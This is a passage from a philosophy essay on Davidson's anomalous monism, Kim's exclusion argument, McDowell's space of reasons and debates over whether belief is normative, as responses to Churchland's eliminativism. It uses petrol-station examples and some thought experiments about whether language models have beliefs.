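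On the *minimal* reading, a believer need only make the inferences that every mind makes. Interpreters do insist on these, but a theory of the brain's organisation might capture them. Brian Loar proposed fifteen constraints to do this, one of which is that a person who believes *not (p or q)* believes neither p nor q. He thought that such constraints could correspond to relations among *functional states*, which are physical states picked out by their causes and effects. A cerebroscope that detected functional states could never show a belief that violated minimal rationality, so its readings would never conflict with the constitutive ideal. Jackman concludes that the first premise fails on the robust reading and the second fails on the minimal one.

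A Davidsonian could reply that interpreters use neither standard, since they tolerate almost any single lapse but not a general breakdown. The demands of rationality also conflict. Someone with an hour to make a decision cannot both gather all the evidence and check every inference, and there may be no fixed ranking to determine which she should neglect. If so, no list of constraints would capture the standard interpreters use. That conclusion is plausible but unproven. It also concerns how people ought to reason, and there might still be laws about how they do reason. Davidson's case for anomalism is therefore incomplete.

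If Jackman and Loar are right, beliefs could still exist. They would be functional states, and people would have them as long as their brains had the right organisation. But neuroscientists could discover that human brains lack this organisation, so Davidson would lose the guarantee that no such discovery could count against belief.

### Whether mental properties make a difference

Critics say that anomalous monism leads to *epiphenomenalism* about mental properties, the view that these properties have no effects. On Davidson's account, Ines's decision moves her foot because it is a physical event, and strict laws apply to it only under a physical description. The fact that it was a decision to buy cheaper petrol seems to contribute nothing. Similarly, when a dictionary falls off a shelf and dents the floor, the dent is due to the dictionary's weight, not its definitions.

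Kim, in *The myth of non-reductive materialism* (1989), argued that anomalous monism makes the mental irrelevant in this way. For him, being a realist about the mental requires more than saying that mental events exist. In a passage quoted in *Causal Inheritance*, he says that mental properties must be causal properties, which allow an event to have causal relations it would otherwise lack. His later argument, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, derives a contradiction from five claims:

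- the mental has effects;
- the mental depends on the physical;
- every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause;
- a sufficient cause leaves no room for a separate one;
- mental properties are not reducible to physical properties.

Kim rejected the last claim. If he is right, a materialist who wants to keep beliefs and desires has to reduce them to something physical, and one who is sure this can't be done has a reason to eliminate them.

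Davidson answered his critics in "Thinking Causes", published with responses from Kim and others in *Mental causation* (Heil and Mele, 1993). He argued that only events, not properties, cause anything, so it makes no sense to ask which property an event caused something "by virtue of". This keeps his position consistent, but it doesn't answer the worry. We can ask instead why the dictionary's weight explains the dent and its definitions do not, and whether beliefs are more like the weight or the definitions.

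Davidson's best reply is that he denied only strict laws, and that many non-strict laws about beliefs and desires support explanations. The content of Ines's belief made a difference to what she did, because she would have stopped at the first station if she had thought the prices were equal. By contrast, a dictionary of the same weight with different definitions would have left the same dent in the floor.

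Davidson also appealed to *supervenience*, the principle that two events can't differ mentally without differing physically. He reasoned that if a mental difference always brings a physical difference, then it makes a difference to what an event causes. But the definitions in two dictionaries also can't differ unless the ink differs, and the definitions are still irrelevant to the dent. The principle also seems to imply exceptionless laws from physical states to mental ones, which Davidson had denied. He answered that the dependence holds only other things being equal. McLaughlin (2015), in *A dilemma for anomalous monism*, defends Davidson against one version of this problem but thinks that a related one remains unsolved.

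Davidson could add that the physicist and the passenger explain different things. The physicist explains why a foot moved, while the passenger explains why Ines stopped for cheaper petrol. This is a reasonable answer to Kim's claim that one explanation leaves no room for another. But it assumes that there are actions, which an eliminativist may deny.

### What irreducibility protects

If Davidson's anomalous monism is right, each kind of belief need not match a kind of neural state. Neuroscientists might find no neural state shared by everyone who believes that rhubarb is nourishing, but this would not be evidence that nobody believes it. Anomalous monism therefore weakens Churchland's complaint that folk psychology shows no sign of reducing to neuroscience.

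Churchland agrees with Davidson that propositional attitudes such as belief do not reduce to neuroscience. Unlike Davidson, he infers that people should replace folk psychology, the theory that posits these attitudes, with one better integrated with the rest of physical science. Demons do not reduce to anything in neuroscience either, and nobody takes this as a reason to believe in them.

Davidson also cannot use token identity to show that beliefs exist. He already assumes in his first principle that there are mental events, so an eliminativist will reject the argument at its first step.

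In later work Davidson argued that explanations in every science except basic physics pick out a few causes of interest from a much larger set, and that none of these sciences has strict laws. This helps him in one way, because it suggests that beliefs can exist without strict laws about them, just as volcanoes exist without strict laws in geology. But it also means that the mind isn't special in lacking strict laws, so their absence can't be what protects belief from being discarded.

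According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson may have confused two questions: why mental concepts don't figure in strict laws, and why we shouldn't replace them with concepts that do. The appeal to rationality may answer the second question better than the first, because we want to know a person's reasons, and an account of her muscles won't give us those. But wanting this kind of explanation isn't enough to justify keeping mental concepts, since people also want astrological predictions. Davidson also needs the premise that having beliefs consists in showing enough of the rational pattern, and that people do show it. Anomalism alone gives him no argument against elimination, but with this premise he has one even if anomalism is false.

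### A network whose every weight is known

Suppose researchers know every weight of a language model and can record every activation. They can calculate the probability of each next token and predict that the model will print "The second station is cheaper". But they can't tell from this alone whether the model has judged that the second station is cheaper. They also have to consider how the sentence fits with what else the model prints and does. Davidson made the same claim about people: someone could know the entire physical history of the world and still be unable to predict or explain a single mental event when it is described in mental terms.

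If the model makes this judgement, by token identity the judgement is some physical event, presumably in the computer that runs the model. Researchers may not find a neat set of activations that corresponds to it. Davidson later thought that the physical descriptions used in strict laws would cover regions of space much larger than the agent. His argument also covers only events, not lasting states, so it doesn't imply that a standing belief is identical with anything in the weights.

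Anomalism rules out an exceptionless translation from activations into beliefs, but it allows reliable correlations of the kind that probes find. Davidson expected rough generalisations linking the mental and the physical, and he said that if one kind of mental event has usually accompanied one kind of physical event, we often have good reason to expect it to do so again. A probe that is right 95% or even 99.9% of the time is therefore no evidence against him.

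The thesis has consequences for cases where the evidence conflicts, though it may look too safe because even a perfect record on the cases tested would not refute it. Suppose a probe that has always been reliable indicates that a model believes the second station is cheaper. Yet the model keeps sending drivers who want to save money to the first, however they phrase the question, and gives the lower price there as its reason. Davidson would say that the probe has stopped tracking what the model believes. Jackman's functionalist could trust the probe if it detected the right functional state. Anomalous monism still allows an interpreter to use the probe as evidence of what a model believes when the model's behaviour is sparse or ambiguous.

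## The space of reasons as a distinct kind of explanation

Davidson could reply to Kim that the physicist and Ines's passenger explain different things. McDowell centred his own defence of belief on this idea. He holds that there are two quite different ways to make something intelligible, and that beliefs and desires belong to only one of them.

He took his main phrase from Wilfrid Sellars. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars wrote that to say someone knows something is to place her state in the "logical space of reasons", not to describe her empirically. If Ines says she knows that the second petrol station is cheaper, we can ask how she knows, and her answer has to support her claim, not just mention something that happened beforehand.

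Sellars's remark is about knowledge, but McDowell, in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, connects it with what Sellars says elsewhere about "epistemic" facts. Sellars used "epistemic" so broadly that he applied it even to thinking of a celestial city, which nobody could know to exist, as McDowell (1998) points out in *The Constitutive Ideal of Rationality*. McDowell therefore takes the space of reasons to contain every thought that is about something, true or false.

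### One cancelled trip, explained in two ways

Ines plans to walk along a mountain ridge on Saturday. On Friday evening she reads a forecast of thunderstorms and cancels the trip.

A psychologist might explain this by citing a survey showing that nine in ten walkers cancel after reading such a forecast. A neuroscientist might trace the signals from Ines's eyes through her brain to the finger that presses "cancel". Both would be presenting the event, in McDowell's words, as "a particular instance of how things generally tend to happen".

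Her walking companion explains it differently. Lightning is dangerous on a ridge, the forecast is good evidence that there will be lightning, and Ines wants to get home safely, so cancelling was sensible. He makes sense of her decision by showing that it was, at least roughly, the one she ought to have made.

Both explanations mention the mind, since the psychologist's survey is also about people who read and decide, but they differ in how they treat failure. Suppose Ines reads the forecast and goes anyway. The psychologist will count her in the remaining tenth, while her companion will think either that she has made a mistake or that she has a reason he doesn't know about.

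Pietroski (1996), reviewing McDowell's *Mind and World*, gives another example. Holmes and Watson look at the same scene, but only Holmes judges that a snake killed the victim. Differences in their pasts and nervous systems help explain why they disagree. But Holmes also had reasons, and Watson changed his mind once he saw them. Pietroski concludes that reasons may be causes but are not *mere* causes. On this reading, McDowell need not return to the view Davidson attacked in 1963, that reasons don't cause actions.

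### Why causal roles are not enough

In *Functionalism and Anomalous Monism* (1985), McDowell argued against functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of its causal role. He criticized Loar's proposal that relations among functional states could mirror the constraints of rationality. For example, a brain might have one state for the belief that *p and q* and another for the belief that *not p*, wired so that the first prevents the second.

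According to *The Role of Normativity and Rationality in Establishing Mental Anomalism* (Brink, 2012), McDowell's argument is about what such a network would explain, and he doesn't deny that there could be one.

1. We often explain why someone believes that p by saying that it follows from something else she believes.
2. This explanation relies on the general notion of one thing following from another, which determines what she ought to infer, whether or not she infers it.
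3. A specification of causal roles states only which states tend to produce or prevent which others.
4. So it leaves out the notion on which the explanation relies.

Loar said that his constraints don't require a believer to have even rudimentary skill at drawing inferences. McDowell replies that these constraints describe what minds happen to do, whereas we understand a thinker by comparing her with an ideal she only partly grasps.

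A functionalist could try to add constraints until they described a perfect logician. McDowell thought something like a proof ruled this out, because there is no mechanical test for logical validity in general. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every argument in standard first-order logic, whether the conclusion follows. If a machine's workings matched the whole structure of deductive reason, it seems we could use the machine as such a test.

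This proves less than McDowell needs. A program can list all the valid arguments of first-order logic, although it can't identify all the invalid ones. Besides, Loar was trying to describe believers, who don't match the ideal either. He could say that a person's partial grasp of logic consists in the causal roles of her states. The argument therefore depends on the second and third steps, and on whether belief can be described without any "ought".

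According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDowell's ideal covers not only deduction but also how to weigh evidence, how to act and what is worth wanting, and he thinks our conception of it may need correcting. Suppose a man cancels a holiday because the friend who planned it with him has fallen ill, although she urges him to go. Someone who at first finds this pointless may come to see loyalty as a good reason, and so change their view of what is reasonable. If the standards can change in ways nobody can foresee, no fixed list of causal roles will capture them.

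The Encyclopedia objects that in most such cases we simply learn something new about the person. It also objects that there might still be exact laws about what people will do, a problem Davidson's argument also faces. This second objection damages McDowell's case for anomalism, but not his claim that someone who could predict the cancellation might still not understand the man's reasons.

### McDowell's dispute with Rorty

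In the 1998 paper, McDowell argues that Sellars's space of reasons and Davidson's constitutive ideal of rationality serve the same purpose, which is to separate concepts such as belief from those of the natural sciences. The concepts are separate because we can describe how beliefs depend on one another only by appeal to an ideal of rationality. Holism alone doesn't explain the separation, since the concepts of biology may also depend on one another.

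Richard Rorty, an American philosopher who admired both Davidson and Sellars, wanted to drop this thesis. According to McDowell, Rorty feared that it would make the mind look peculiar and cut off from the rest of the world. Philosophers would then feel obliged to explain how the two connect, a task from which Rorty and Davidson both wanted to free them. Rorty read Sellars as making the more modest point that to have knowledge is to be able to win an argument, which nobody can do without arguing. McDowell thinks this misreads Sellars, because it doesn't fit the example of the celestial city.

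He also thinks we need the thesis to escape the problem that worried Rorty. Modern science matured partly by separating the two kinds of understanding, so that reading nature as a meaningful text no longer counted as science. On a reading McDowell takes from Gilbert Ryle, Descartes sensed that thought was special but mistook relations of justification for a kind of mechanism. No material mechanism seemed adequate, so he supposed there was an immaterial one. McDowell could say that Churchland, though he posits no immaterial mind, makes a similar mistake when he treats the step from *p* and *if p then q* to *q* as a process governed by a law like those of physics.

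Rorty could accept much of this history. He could say that Descartes mistook two useful ways of talking for two kinds of thing, and that we can point this out without claiming that one way of talking cannot be reduced to the other. So this diagnosis does not settle the dispute, and McDowell still needs his argument against Loar.

They also disagreed about truth. Rorty held that Davidson's theories of truth only describe how people use their sentences and have nothing to do with truth as an aim of inquiry. McDowell answered that a theory which tells us when "Schnee ist weiss" is true also tells us when German speakers would be correct to assert it. This seems right, and it matters for belief because an interpreter who knows what someone's sentence means also knows what would make that person mistaken.

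### Interpretation as a way of finding things out

In discussing irreducibility in *Mental Events*, Davidson also mentions Quine's thesis of indeterminacy, that there may be no fact about which of several interpretations is correct. McDowell has reservations about the connection because it suggests that we find out facts about the physical world but merely make sense of people, as though minds were less real. In his view, "making sense of people is a case of finding out how things are".

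Suppose Ines tells her companion that she cancelled because of the storm, but he suspects that she wants to avoid him after a quarrel. Either reason would make her decision sensible, but he wants to know which one she acted on. If the forecast improves on Saturday morning and she still refuses to go, that supports his suspicion. He relies on standards of good reasoning throughout, and he can still get the answer wrong. So if McDowell is right, a judgement about what someone believes can be normative without being a mere recommendation. McDowell's account also leaves little room for conventionalism, the view that a community decides who has beliefs.

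Davidson could give up the link between anomalism and indeterminacy without losing much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he thought anomalism did not depend on indeterminacy. He also regarded some competing interpretations as different notations for the same facts, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures.

McDowell does little in the 1998 paper to prove that there are such facts. He says that denying them is an extreme move in the kind of philosophy Descartes began. But an eliminativist may deny them because of evidence from neuroscience, whatever Descartes thought.

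### Idealised models and biological functions

Explanation by reasons may be less distinctive than McDowell thinks. Economists often explain what people buy with a model in which buyers always choose what they value most of the things they can afford. Real buyers don't always do so, but the model can still explain sales if buyers behave roughly as it predicts. Physicists similarly treat the molecules of a gas as points without volume. Perhaps Ines's companion is also using an idealised model, which he corrects for tiredness and haste. If so, he is giving an ordinary causal explanation, and neuroscientists might one day replace his model with a better one.

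McDowell could reply that the two kinds of ideal differ in what is at fault when something doesn't match them. When a gas departs from the ideal gas law, the law is inaccurate, and nothing is wrong with the gas. But if Ines cancels because she read the forecast for another town with the same name, the mistake is hers, and our standard for good evidence doesn't need correcting. Brink notes that McDowell regards this "critical dimension" as a mark of explanation by reasons.

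However, biologists also speak of failure. A heart that doesn't pump is defective, even if many hearts are like it. Macdonald, in *The Two Natures*, uses biological function to argue that natural science already contains explanations that involve norms and don't depend on laws. He thinks such explanations might extend to reasoning. Papineau (1999) also denies that norms of judgement raise any special problem for naturalists.

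In a 1999 reply that Macdonald quotes, McDowell groups "merely biological phenomena" with physics and puts only rational activity on the other side. The possibility of failure isn't enough to justify this division. He says that a creature responds to reasons as such only if it can ask whether they are good ones, an ability he thinks humans gain by learning a language. Unlike a heart, Ines can discover that she read the wrong forecast, see that she no longer has grounds for cancelling, and change her mind for that reason.

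A defender of causal models could include this kind of self-correction in the model. McDowell could reply that the modeller must already know what counts as a good reason to recognise the change as a correction. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to explain reasoning without the notion of a good reason. It doesn't show that a causal model would miss anything that happens in Ines's brain, but McDowell's argument doesn't require that.

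### How McDowell's bar to elimination differs from Davidson's

Davidson argues that having beliefs takes a largely rational pattern, which people show whatever their brains are like. McDowell starts instead from the kind of explanation in which beliefs appear. Churchland assumes that folk psychology and neuroscience are both meant to explain how things generally happen, so the better theory can replace the worse. If we use beliefs to give a different kind of explanation, the success of neuroscience is no reason to discard them.

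McDowell's version doesn't require every mental event to be a physical event, or every case of causation to fall under a strict law. So it could be right even if anomalous monism is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDowell suggested that Davidson's principle about causation and laws conflicts with Davidson's own rejection of the division between concepts and the raw experience they supposedly organise.

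Suppose a language model that manages Ines's bookings reads the forecast and cancels her trip. Davidson would ask whether the cancellation fits the rest of what the model does. McDowell would also ask whether the model can assess the forecast as a reason to cancel, and not just react to it.

Sellars's phrase doesn't by itself protect belief from elimination. In the same 1956 essay, he suggested that people understand minds through a theory. Valencia (2025), in *Reason, Nature, and the Image of Man-in-the-World*, reads him as holding that norms are irreducible but that the scientific picture of the world is more fundamental. McDowell rejects that ranking because he thinks science is one way of understanding nature and doesn't determine everything nature includes.

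The main weakness of McDowell's version is that a distinct kind of explanation may not apply to anything. People once explained thunder by a god's anger. Their explanations appealed to reasons, but were false because nobody was angry. An eliminativist could say the same about explanations of human behaviour. McDowell's view that interpretation is factual doesn't help him, since a factual inquiry can also find that there are no reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related criticism that McDowell describes a style of explanation showing people as they ought to be, but doesn't establish that they mostly think and act as they ought. To rule out elimination, he needs Davidson's premise that they do.

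## Constitutive and merely evaluative normativity

McDowell holds that we understand people by comparing what they think with what they ought to think. Davidson holds that a creature must largely meet the standards of rationality to have any thoughts. Philosophers have used "the normativity of the mental" for both of these different claims and for several others. Only some of these claims would pose a problem for eliminativism.

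### Five claims about norms and belief

Davidson held that attitudes have a "normative element", but he did not mean that attributing a belief praises or blames the believer. In *The Normativity of Intentionality*, Yoo points out that we usually report beliefs neutrally, and that Davidson thought such reports are true or false in the same way as reports about planets. She argues that the normative element must be compatible with both points, must be essential to attitudes, and must have no counterpart in descriptions of planets. She finds four strands in his writing that might together meet these conditions.

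One claim about the normativity of the mental is that attitudes are open to *appraisal*. Ines's belief about petrol prices, for example, may be well or badly supported. But people also appraise hearts, clocks and table settings, as Yoo notes, and a knife that won't cut bread is a bad knife. Some standards of appraisal have nothing to do with what a thing is. A pebble may make a good or bad paperweight, but it would be the same pebble if paper didn't exist. A standard like this is an *evaluative norm*, whereas a *constitutive norm* is part of what makes a thing what it is.

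Interpreters also *use* norms. Ines's passenger relies on his own sense of what is reasonable to work out why she drove past the first station. Devin Curry has argued that people use many norms besides those of rationality when they attribute beliefs. But a physicist who studies quarks also relies on standards of good reasoning, and this doesn't make quarks normative. Davidson answered that the physicist doesn't have to find the quarks reasonable, while someone who studies a mind must both reason well and find the mind reasonable. Yoo calls this reflexivity.

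The argument depends on a claim about what makes a belief the belief it is. Davidson thought that if we are certain a woman believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and she then says something that seems to mean Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misunderstood her. His reason was that we identify a belief largely by its logical relations to the person's other attitudes, not that people seldom contradict themselves. If those relations change, so does the belief. I will call this the *pattern requirement*.

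Beliefs also have *correctness conditions*: the belief that the second station is cheaper is correct if and only if the second station is cheaper. But Ines could instead imagine that it is cheaper, and then she would make no mistake if it weren't. Some philosophers therefore add that belief, unlike imagination, brings an *obligation*, so that Ines ought not to believe that the station is cheaper unless it is. We can test this with a belief that makes no difference to her. Suppose she idly believes that she has passed eleven lampposts when she has passed twelve. If she has gone wrong in some way beyond having a false belief, then belief itself brings an obligation.

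### Does belief come with an "ought"?

Ralph Wedgwood, Nishi Shah, Paul Boghossian and Pascal Engel think it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), Wedgwood holds that the requirement is distinctive of belief and gives a person a decisive reason for or against having a particular belief.

Shah and David Velleman supported this view with an observation about deliberation. When Ines asks herself whether to believe that the second station is cheaper, she finds that she is asking whether it is cheaper. It doesn't occur to her to ask whether the belief would be comforting. Their explanation is that anyone who asks what to believe is using the concept of belief, and so already accepts that a belief ought to be true. *Is There an 'Ought' in Belief?* replies that the norm adds nothing to this explanation, and defends the rival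 view that belief has truth as its aim. This reply has some force, because people who accept that they ought to keep their promises still think about the advantages of breaking them, so accepting a norm doesn't usually keep other considerations out of mind.

It is also hard to state the obligation exactly. Three versions are:

- One ought to believe that p if and only if p.
- One ought to believe that p only if p.
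- One may believe that p if and only if p.

The "if and only if" version with "ought" requires Ines to believe every truth, which nobody could do. Weakening it to "only if" removes this demand but leaves the norm with almost no content. As Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi pointed out, if p is false, it follows only that Ines isn't obliged to believe it, and she might still be permitted to. The version with "may" forbids false beliefs, but it never requires her to believe anything, so it doesn't explain why she ought to accept what her evidence plainly supports.

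Engel (2007), in *Belief and Normativity*, describes Nick Zangwill's distinction between *vertical* requirements, which connect beliefs with the world, and *horizontal* ones, which connect beliefs with each other or with other mental states. Frank Jackson's example of a horizontal requirement is that a person who accepts p and that p implies q ought to accept q. Churchland offered a very similar generalisation as a law about what people do believe.

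In *The norms of the mental*, Engel accepts Davidson's norms of rationality but thinks there are more specific ones, including norms for particular concepts and a norm of truth for belief. Davidson disagreed, writing in a passage Engel quotes that "we do not aim at truth but at honest justification."

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss made a related objection. To apply the norm of truth to a belief about which petrol station is cheaper, Ines needs a view on which one is. By then she has already formed the belief, and whichever view she holds will seem to her to satisfy the norm. Normativists have replied that she follows the norm indirectly, by following her evidence. Others compare a belief to a map, which ought to be accurate even though it can't follow a norm. This comparison avoids the objection but makes belief look less distinctive, since hearts also have a function they ought to perform.

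Glüer and Wikforss also deny that norms give beliefs their content. If Ines could think about petrol only if a rule guided her, she would first have to accept that rule. But accepting a rule is already a state with content, so she would need another rule for that state, and so on without end. Normativists can stop the regress by saying that some rules apply to her without guiding her, but then they have to explain what makes those rules apply.

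On Papineau's simpler account of the "ought", norms of judgement prescribe ways to reach the truth, and get their force from moral or personal reasons for caring about it. Ines wants to save money, so she ought to get the price right. She has no such reason to count lampposts correctly, and it is hard to see what is wrong with her belief about them except that it is false. This counts against the claim that every belief brings an obligation, though a normativist can reply that calling a belief false is already a criticism.

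Glüer and Wikforss's most ambitious argument is that the pattern requirement and the obligation are incompatible. They say that it must be possible to break a norm, but a creature cannot break the basic rational connections among its beliefs and still have those beliefs. García-Carpintero quotes them as saying that states connected in this way "cannot stand in normative relations".

Ice hockey suggests that a norm can be constitutive even though people can break it. The ban on spearing an opponent with the stick is part of what makes the game ice hockey, yet players sometimes break it. The ban has to be in force for there to be a game, but players needn't always obey it. In the same way, Ines can occasionally miss an obvious conclusion, as Glüer and Wikforss accept, provided she doesn't do so all the time. But the hockey example doesn't show that any such norm is in force for believers. In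 *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, García-Carpintero distinguishes rules that merely define a kind of practice from rules that are in force, and treats a practice as truly normative only if its rules are in force. For example, we can still say what would have been a foul in a game that people no longer play, although nobody now has to avoid committing one.

### Schroeder on Davidson

Timothy Schroeder (2003), in *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative*, uses a similar distinction against the usual reading of Davidson. He separates a norm's *categorisation scheme*, which sorts things into those that conform and those that don't, from its *force-maker*, which makes it true that one ought to conform. A speed limit of 50 km/h has both, since it sorts drivers by whether they exceed 50 km/h and the law obliges them not to. On a road with no limit, a traffic engineer could sort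 drivers in the same way, but none of them would have a duty to slow down.

The argument, as Engel presents it, runs roughly as follows.

1. A theory of mind is fully normative only if it relies on the force of norms as well as on their categorisation schemes.
2. Davidson uses the standards of rationality to separate sets of attitudes that it would be fairly rational to hold from sets that it would be wildly irrational to hold.
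3. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether anything requires a creature to be rational.
4. So Davidson's theory is not normative.

Engel, who believes in a norm of truth, thinks Schroeder is right about Davidson. We can test the third premise by imagining a proof that nobody is ever obligated to be rational. A radical interpreter would still look for a largely coherent set of attitudes, and still conclude that a speaker without one had no beliefs. Davidson's comparison with length also supports Schroeder, since lengths must be transitive but this doesn't place any obligation on the rods we measure.

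A follower of McDowell might object to the first premise. The engineer can measure speed without knowing any traffic law, but perhaps nobody can say which patterns are rational without relying on a view of what people ought to think. Davidson's theory would then use normative concepts, even though it doesn't prescribe anything. This isn't obvious for deduction. Gottlob Frege regarded the laws of logic as laws of truth, which neither prescribe nor describe how people think. If p is true, and it is true that if p then q, then q is true, whatever anyone ought to infer. The objection is more convincing for evidence and action, where it is harder to describe good reasoning without the word "good". But it shows at most that an interpreter needs the concept of an "ought", which doesn't affect the third premise.

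Bilgrami (2017), in *Norm and Failure in Mind and Meaning*, sees the mind as more normative than Davidson did. As he reads Davidson, beliefs and intentions are causal dispositions subject to principles of rationality. Bilgrami prefers a view he finds in Wittgenstein, that each attitude is itself a commitment. On this view, someone who intends to take an umbrella to work and leaves without it has failed by a standard they set themselves. According to Bilgrami, a heart can't fail in this sense, and when we say that a heart has failed, we mean only that it has stopped doing what hearts tend to do.

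He supports this with a case in which he believes that p but, in a moment of distraction, assents to not-p. If his only failure were inconsistency, he could correct it by giving up either the belief or the assent. But he should plainly withdraw the assent and keep the belief, and he thinks this is because only the belief was a commitment. Davidson could give the same advice for a different reason. The distracted assent fits badly with everything else the speaker says and does, so it probably didn't express a belief. Davidson therefore doesn't need to add commitments to his theory to account for the example.

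### Montminy on holism and flexibility

Montminy (2002), in *Normativité et irréductibilité du mental*, agrees with Davidson that talk of beliefs can't be translated into physical terms, but attributes this to holism and to the flexibility of the principles interpreters use, rather than to an "ought". He examines three of Davidson's arguments from normativity and rejects them all.

Suppose Ines drives past the gas station she has just called cheaper. Her passenger might decide that she misspoke, that she has a discount card for the other station, or that her mind was elsewhere. The best explanation depends on everything else he knows about her, and he has no fixed rule for weighing one explanation against another. That alone would make it hard to match each belief with a physical state.

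We can see how little the "ought" contributes by replacing it with Stich's standard of resemblance. An interpreter who asked only what someone like her would think would still have to weigh many attitudes together, without a fixed rule. If that is enough to prevent a reduction, rationality isn't needed to prevent it. The suggestion is plausible, though holism and flexibility make a reduction difficult without proving it impossible.

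### Which of these claims would block elimination?

Having standards for evaluating beliefs doesn't show that beliefs exist. We can say that a dragon that couldn't breathe fire would be a poor dragon, even though there are no dragons. The fact that interpreters use norms doesn't show that beliefs exist either, since astrologers also follow rules when they cast horoscopes. The same is true of correctness conditions, which specify when a belief would be true but not whether anyone has one.

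The argument against eliminating belief looks stronger if to believe something is to be under an obligation. A vassal, for example, owes service to a lord, and no study of his brain could by itself show that he owes nothing. Neuroscience alone might then be equally unable to show that there are no beliefs. But there are no vassals today, because the institutions that put people under such obligations have gone. An eliminativist could say that nothing has ever put anyone under the obligations that belief is supposed to bring. To answer her, a normativist has to explain where those obligations come from. Papineau's explanation doesn't work, because it makes them depend on whether a person has reason to care about the truth.

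Wedgwood's position shows another way the protection might fall short. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that normativity could be built into our concept of content even if it isn't part of the nature of content. An eliminativist could accept that the concept is normative and still deny that anything has content.

The pattern requirement gives belief more limited protection against elimination. Davidson's premise that people have beliefs because they show enough of the rational pattern contains no "ought", so Schroeder and Montminy could both be right without this supporting Churchland's view. But the premise assumes that the pattern is *sufficient* for belief, and the example of Tahiti and Honolulu suggests only that it is *necessary*. A critic could accept that believers must be largely rational and add that they must also have the right sort of inner states.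 Davidson's defenders need a reason to reject this further requirement, and calling belief normative doesn't give them one.

### A language model that gets the price wrong

Suppose Ines asks a language model which station is cheaper, and it prints "The first" when the second is cheaper. The answer is bad for her purposes, as a stopped clock is, and it is false, as it would be if she had read it on an old leaflet. In both respects the model has gone wrong only by our standards. If her passenger works out that the model must have misread a price, he is using norms of interpretation, but he could try to interpret a randomly generated sentence in the same way.

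To apply the pattern requirement, we have to look at the rest of what the model prints. Perhaps it had just listed the prices correctly, at 1.79 euros a litre for the first station and 1.72 for the second, and it uses "cheaper" properly in hundreds of other comparisons. Then its answer conflicts with a pattern it otherwise keeps to, and if it has beliefs at all, Davidson could say that it has been irrational by its own standards. Or it may have used last week's price list, on which the first station was cheaper. Then its answer fits everything else it prints. It has failed Zangwill's vertical requirement but no horizontal one, and an interpreter should say that it reasoned well but was misinformed.

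On Bilgrami's view, we would also have to ask whether the model was committed to its answer. He thinks someone with a commitment can fail to fulfil it, but must then be disposed to criticise herself and try to do better. So Ines could show the model today's prices and see whether it withdraws the answer, corrects the route it planned and checks the date of the price list next time. She should also give it a bad reason to abandon a correct answer. If it abandons that answer just as readily, its retractions show only that it defers to her.

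Passing this test would be evidence of self-correction, but it wouldn't settle the matter for Bilgrami, because he also connects commitments with feelings of guilt and with a self-conscious first-person point of view. The model's answers about petrol provide little evidence about either. The test also wouldn't show whether the model follows a norm of truth or merely conforms to one because of its training. Davidson requires less. On his account, an answer that conflicts with the prices the model has just listed can count as a mistake by the model's own standards even if the model has no obligation to tell the truth, as long as the rest of its behaviour is coherent enough for it to have beliefs.

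## Eliminativist replies to the appeal to norms

Many defenders of belief want more protection than the pattern requirement gives. On the strongest version of the appeal to norms, the practice of attributing beliefs makes no predictions about the world, so no experiment could refute it. Phlogiston theory, by contrast, implied that a burning metal gives something off, and it became hard to defend once chemists found that the metal gains weight. A standard makes no such prediction. If a mousetrap lets the mice escape, the trap is faulty, and nobody revises the description of what a mousetrap should do. Lapses in reasoning likewise count against the reasoner rather than the standard. Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, therefore call eliminativism a valid argument from a false premise, namely that folk psychology is an empirical theory.

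Churchland stated this defence fairly in 1981 and named the philosopher Daniel Dennett as holding a view like it. He added that its supporters go on to argue that rationality is a matter of how someone handles beliefs and desires, so a theory that only described neural mechanisms couldn't take over as an account of what is rational. He then replied to the defence in about two pages.

### Churchland's answer

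Churchland first compares folk psychology with the gas law, which uses arithmetic to relate a gas's temperature to its pressure, volume and quantity. Relying on arithmetic doesn't make it a law about how gases ought to behave. Folk psychology's law about inferring q from p and *if p then q* relies on logic in the same way. Churchland concludes that the norms come from us, because we happen to value most of the patterns that folk psychology describes, though not all of them. For example, people who want something with all their heart and learn that they can't have it are usually shattered, but nobody thinks that they ought to be.

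This reply works against anyone who finds an "ought" in folk psychology just because it mentions logical relations. Davidson can accept it, since he himself compared attitudes with lengths. But the difference between the two generalisations matters to him, because a man who takes every disappointment calmly may still have wanted what he didn't get, whereas by the pattern requirement a man who never drew even the most obvious conclusions would have no beliefs.

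Churchland could agree with that too. Since he thinks "belief" gets its meaning from such laws, he can say that nothing counts as a belief unless it roughly obeys them, and that nothing obeys them even roughly. The gas law no longer bears on the argument. He and Davidson disagree about whether the laws describe states inside the head or a pattern in what people say and do.

Churchland also denies that folk psychology contains an ideal of rationality. He says its laws describe only a "minimal and truncated" version, which is feeble compared with the reasoning of scientists or even children. So its defenders can't excuse its failures by saying that people fall short of the ideal. Churchland is right about this excuse, but Davidson doesn't need it. The failures Churchland lists, such as the lack of any account of sleep or memory, aren't lapses in anyone's reasoning. A modest standard even helps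 Davidson, because people can meet it more easily. It suits McDowell less, because he would have to say that the laws Churchland lists reflect only our partial grasp of the ideal.

The most ambitious reply is that a better theory could replace the norms along with the beliefs. People learn language with a brain that can already do a great deal, so Churchland asks why good thinking in general should consist in the right relations between sentence-like states. He imagines a future neuroscience that describes the brain's states as "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions. In this theory, a sentence that a speaker confidently asserts is a one-dimensional projection of such a solid, like a shadow on a wall. The theory would have its own standards for judging how well a brain works, such as efficiency and reliability.

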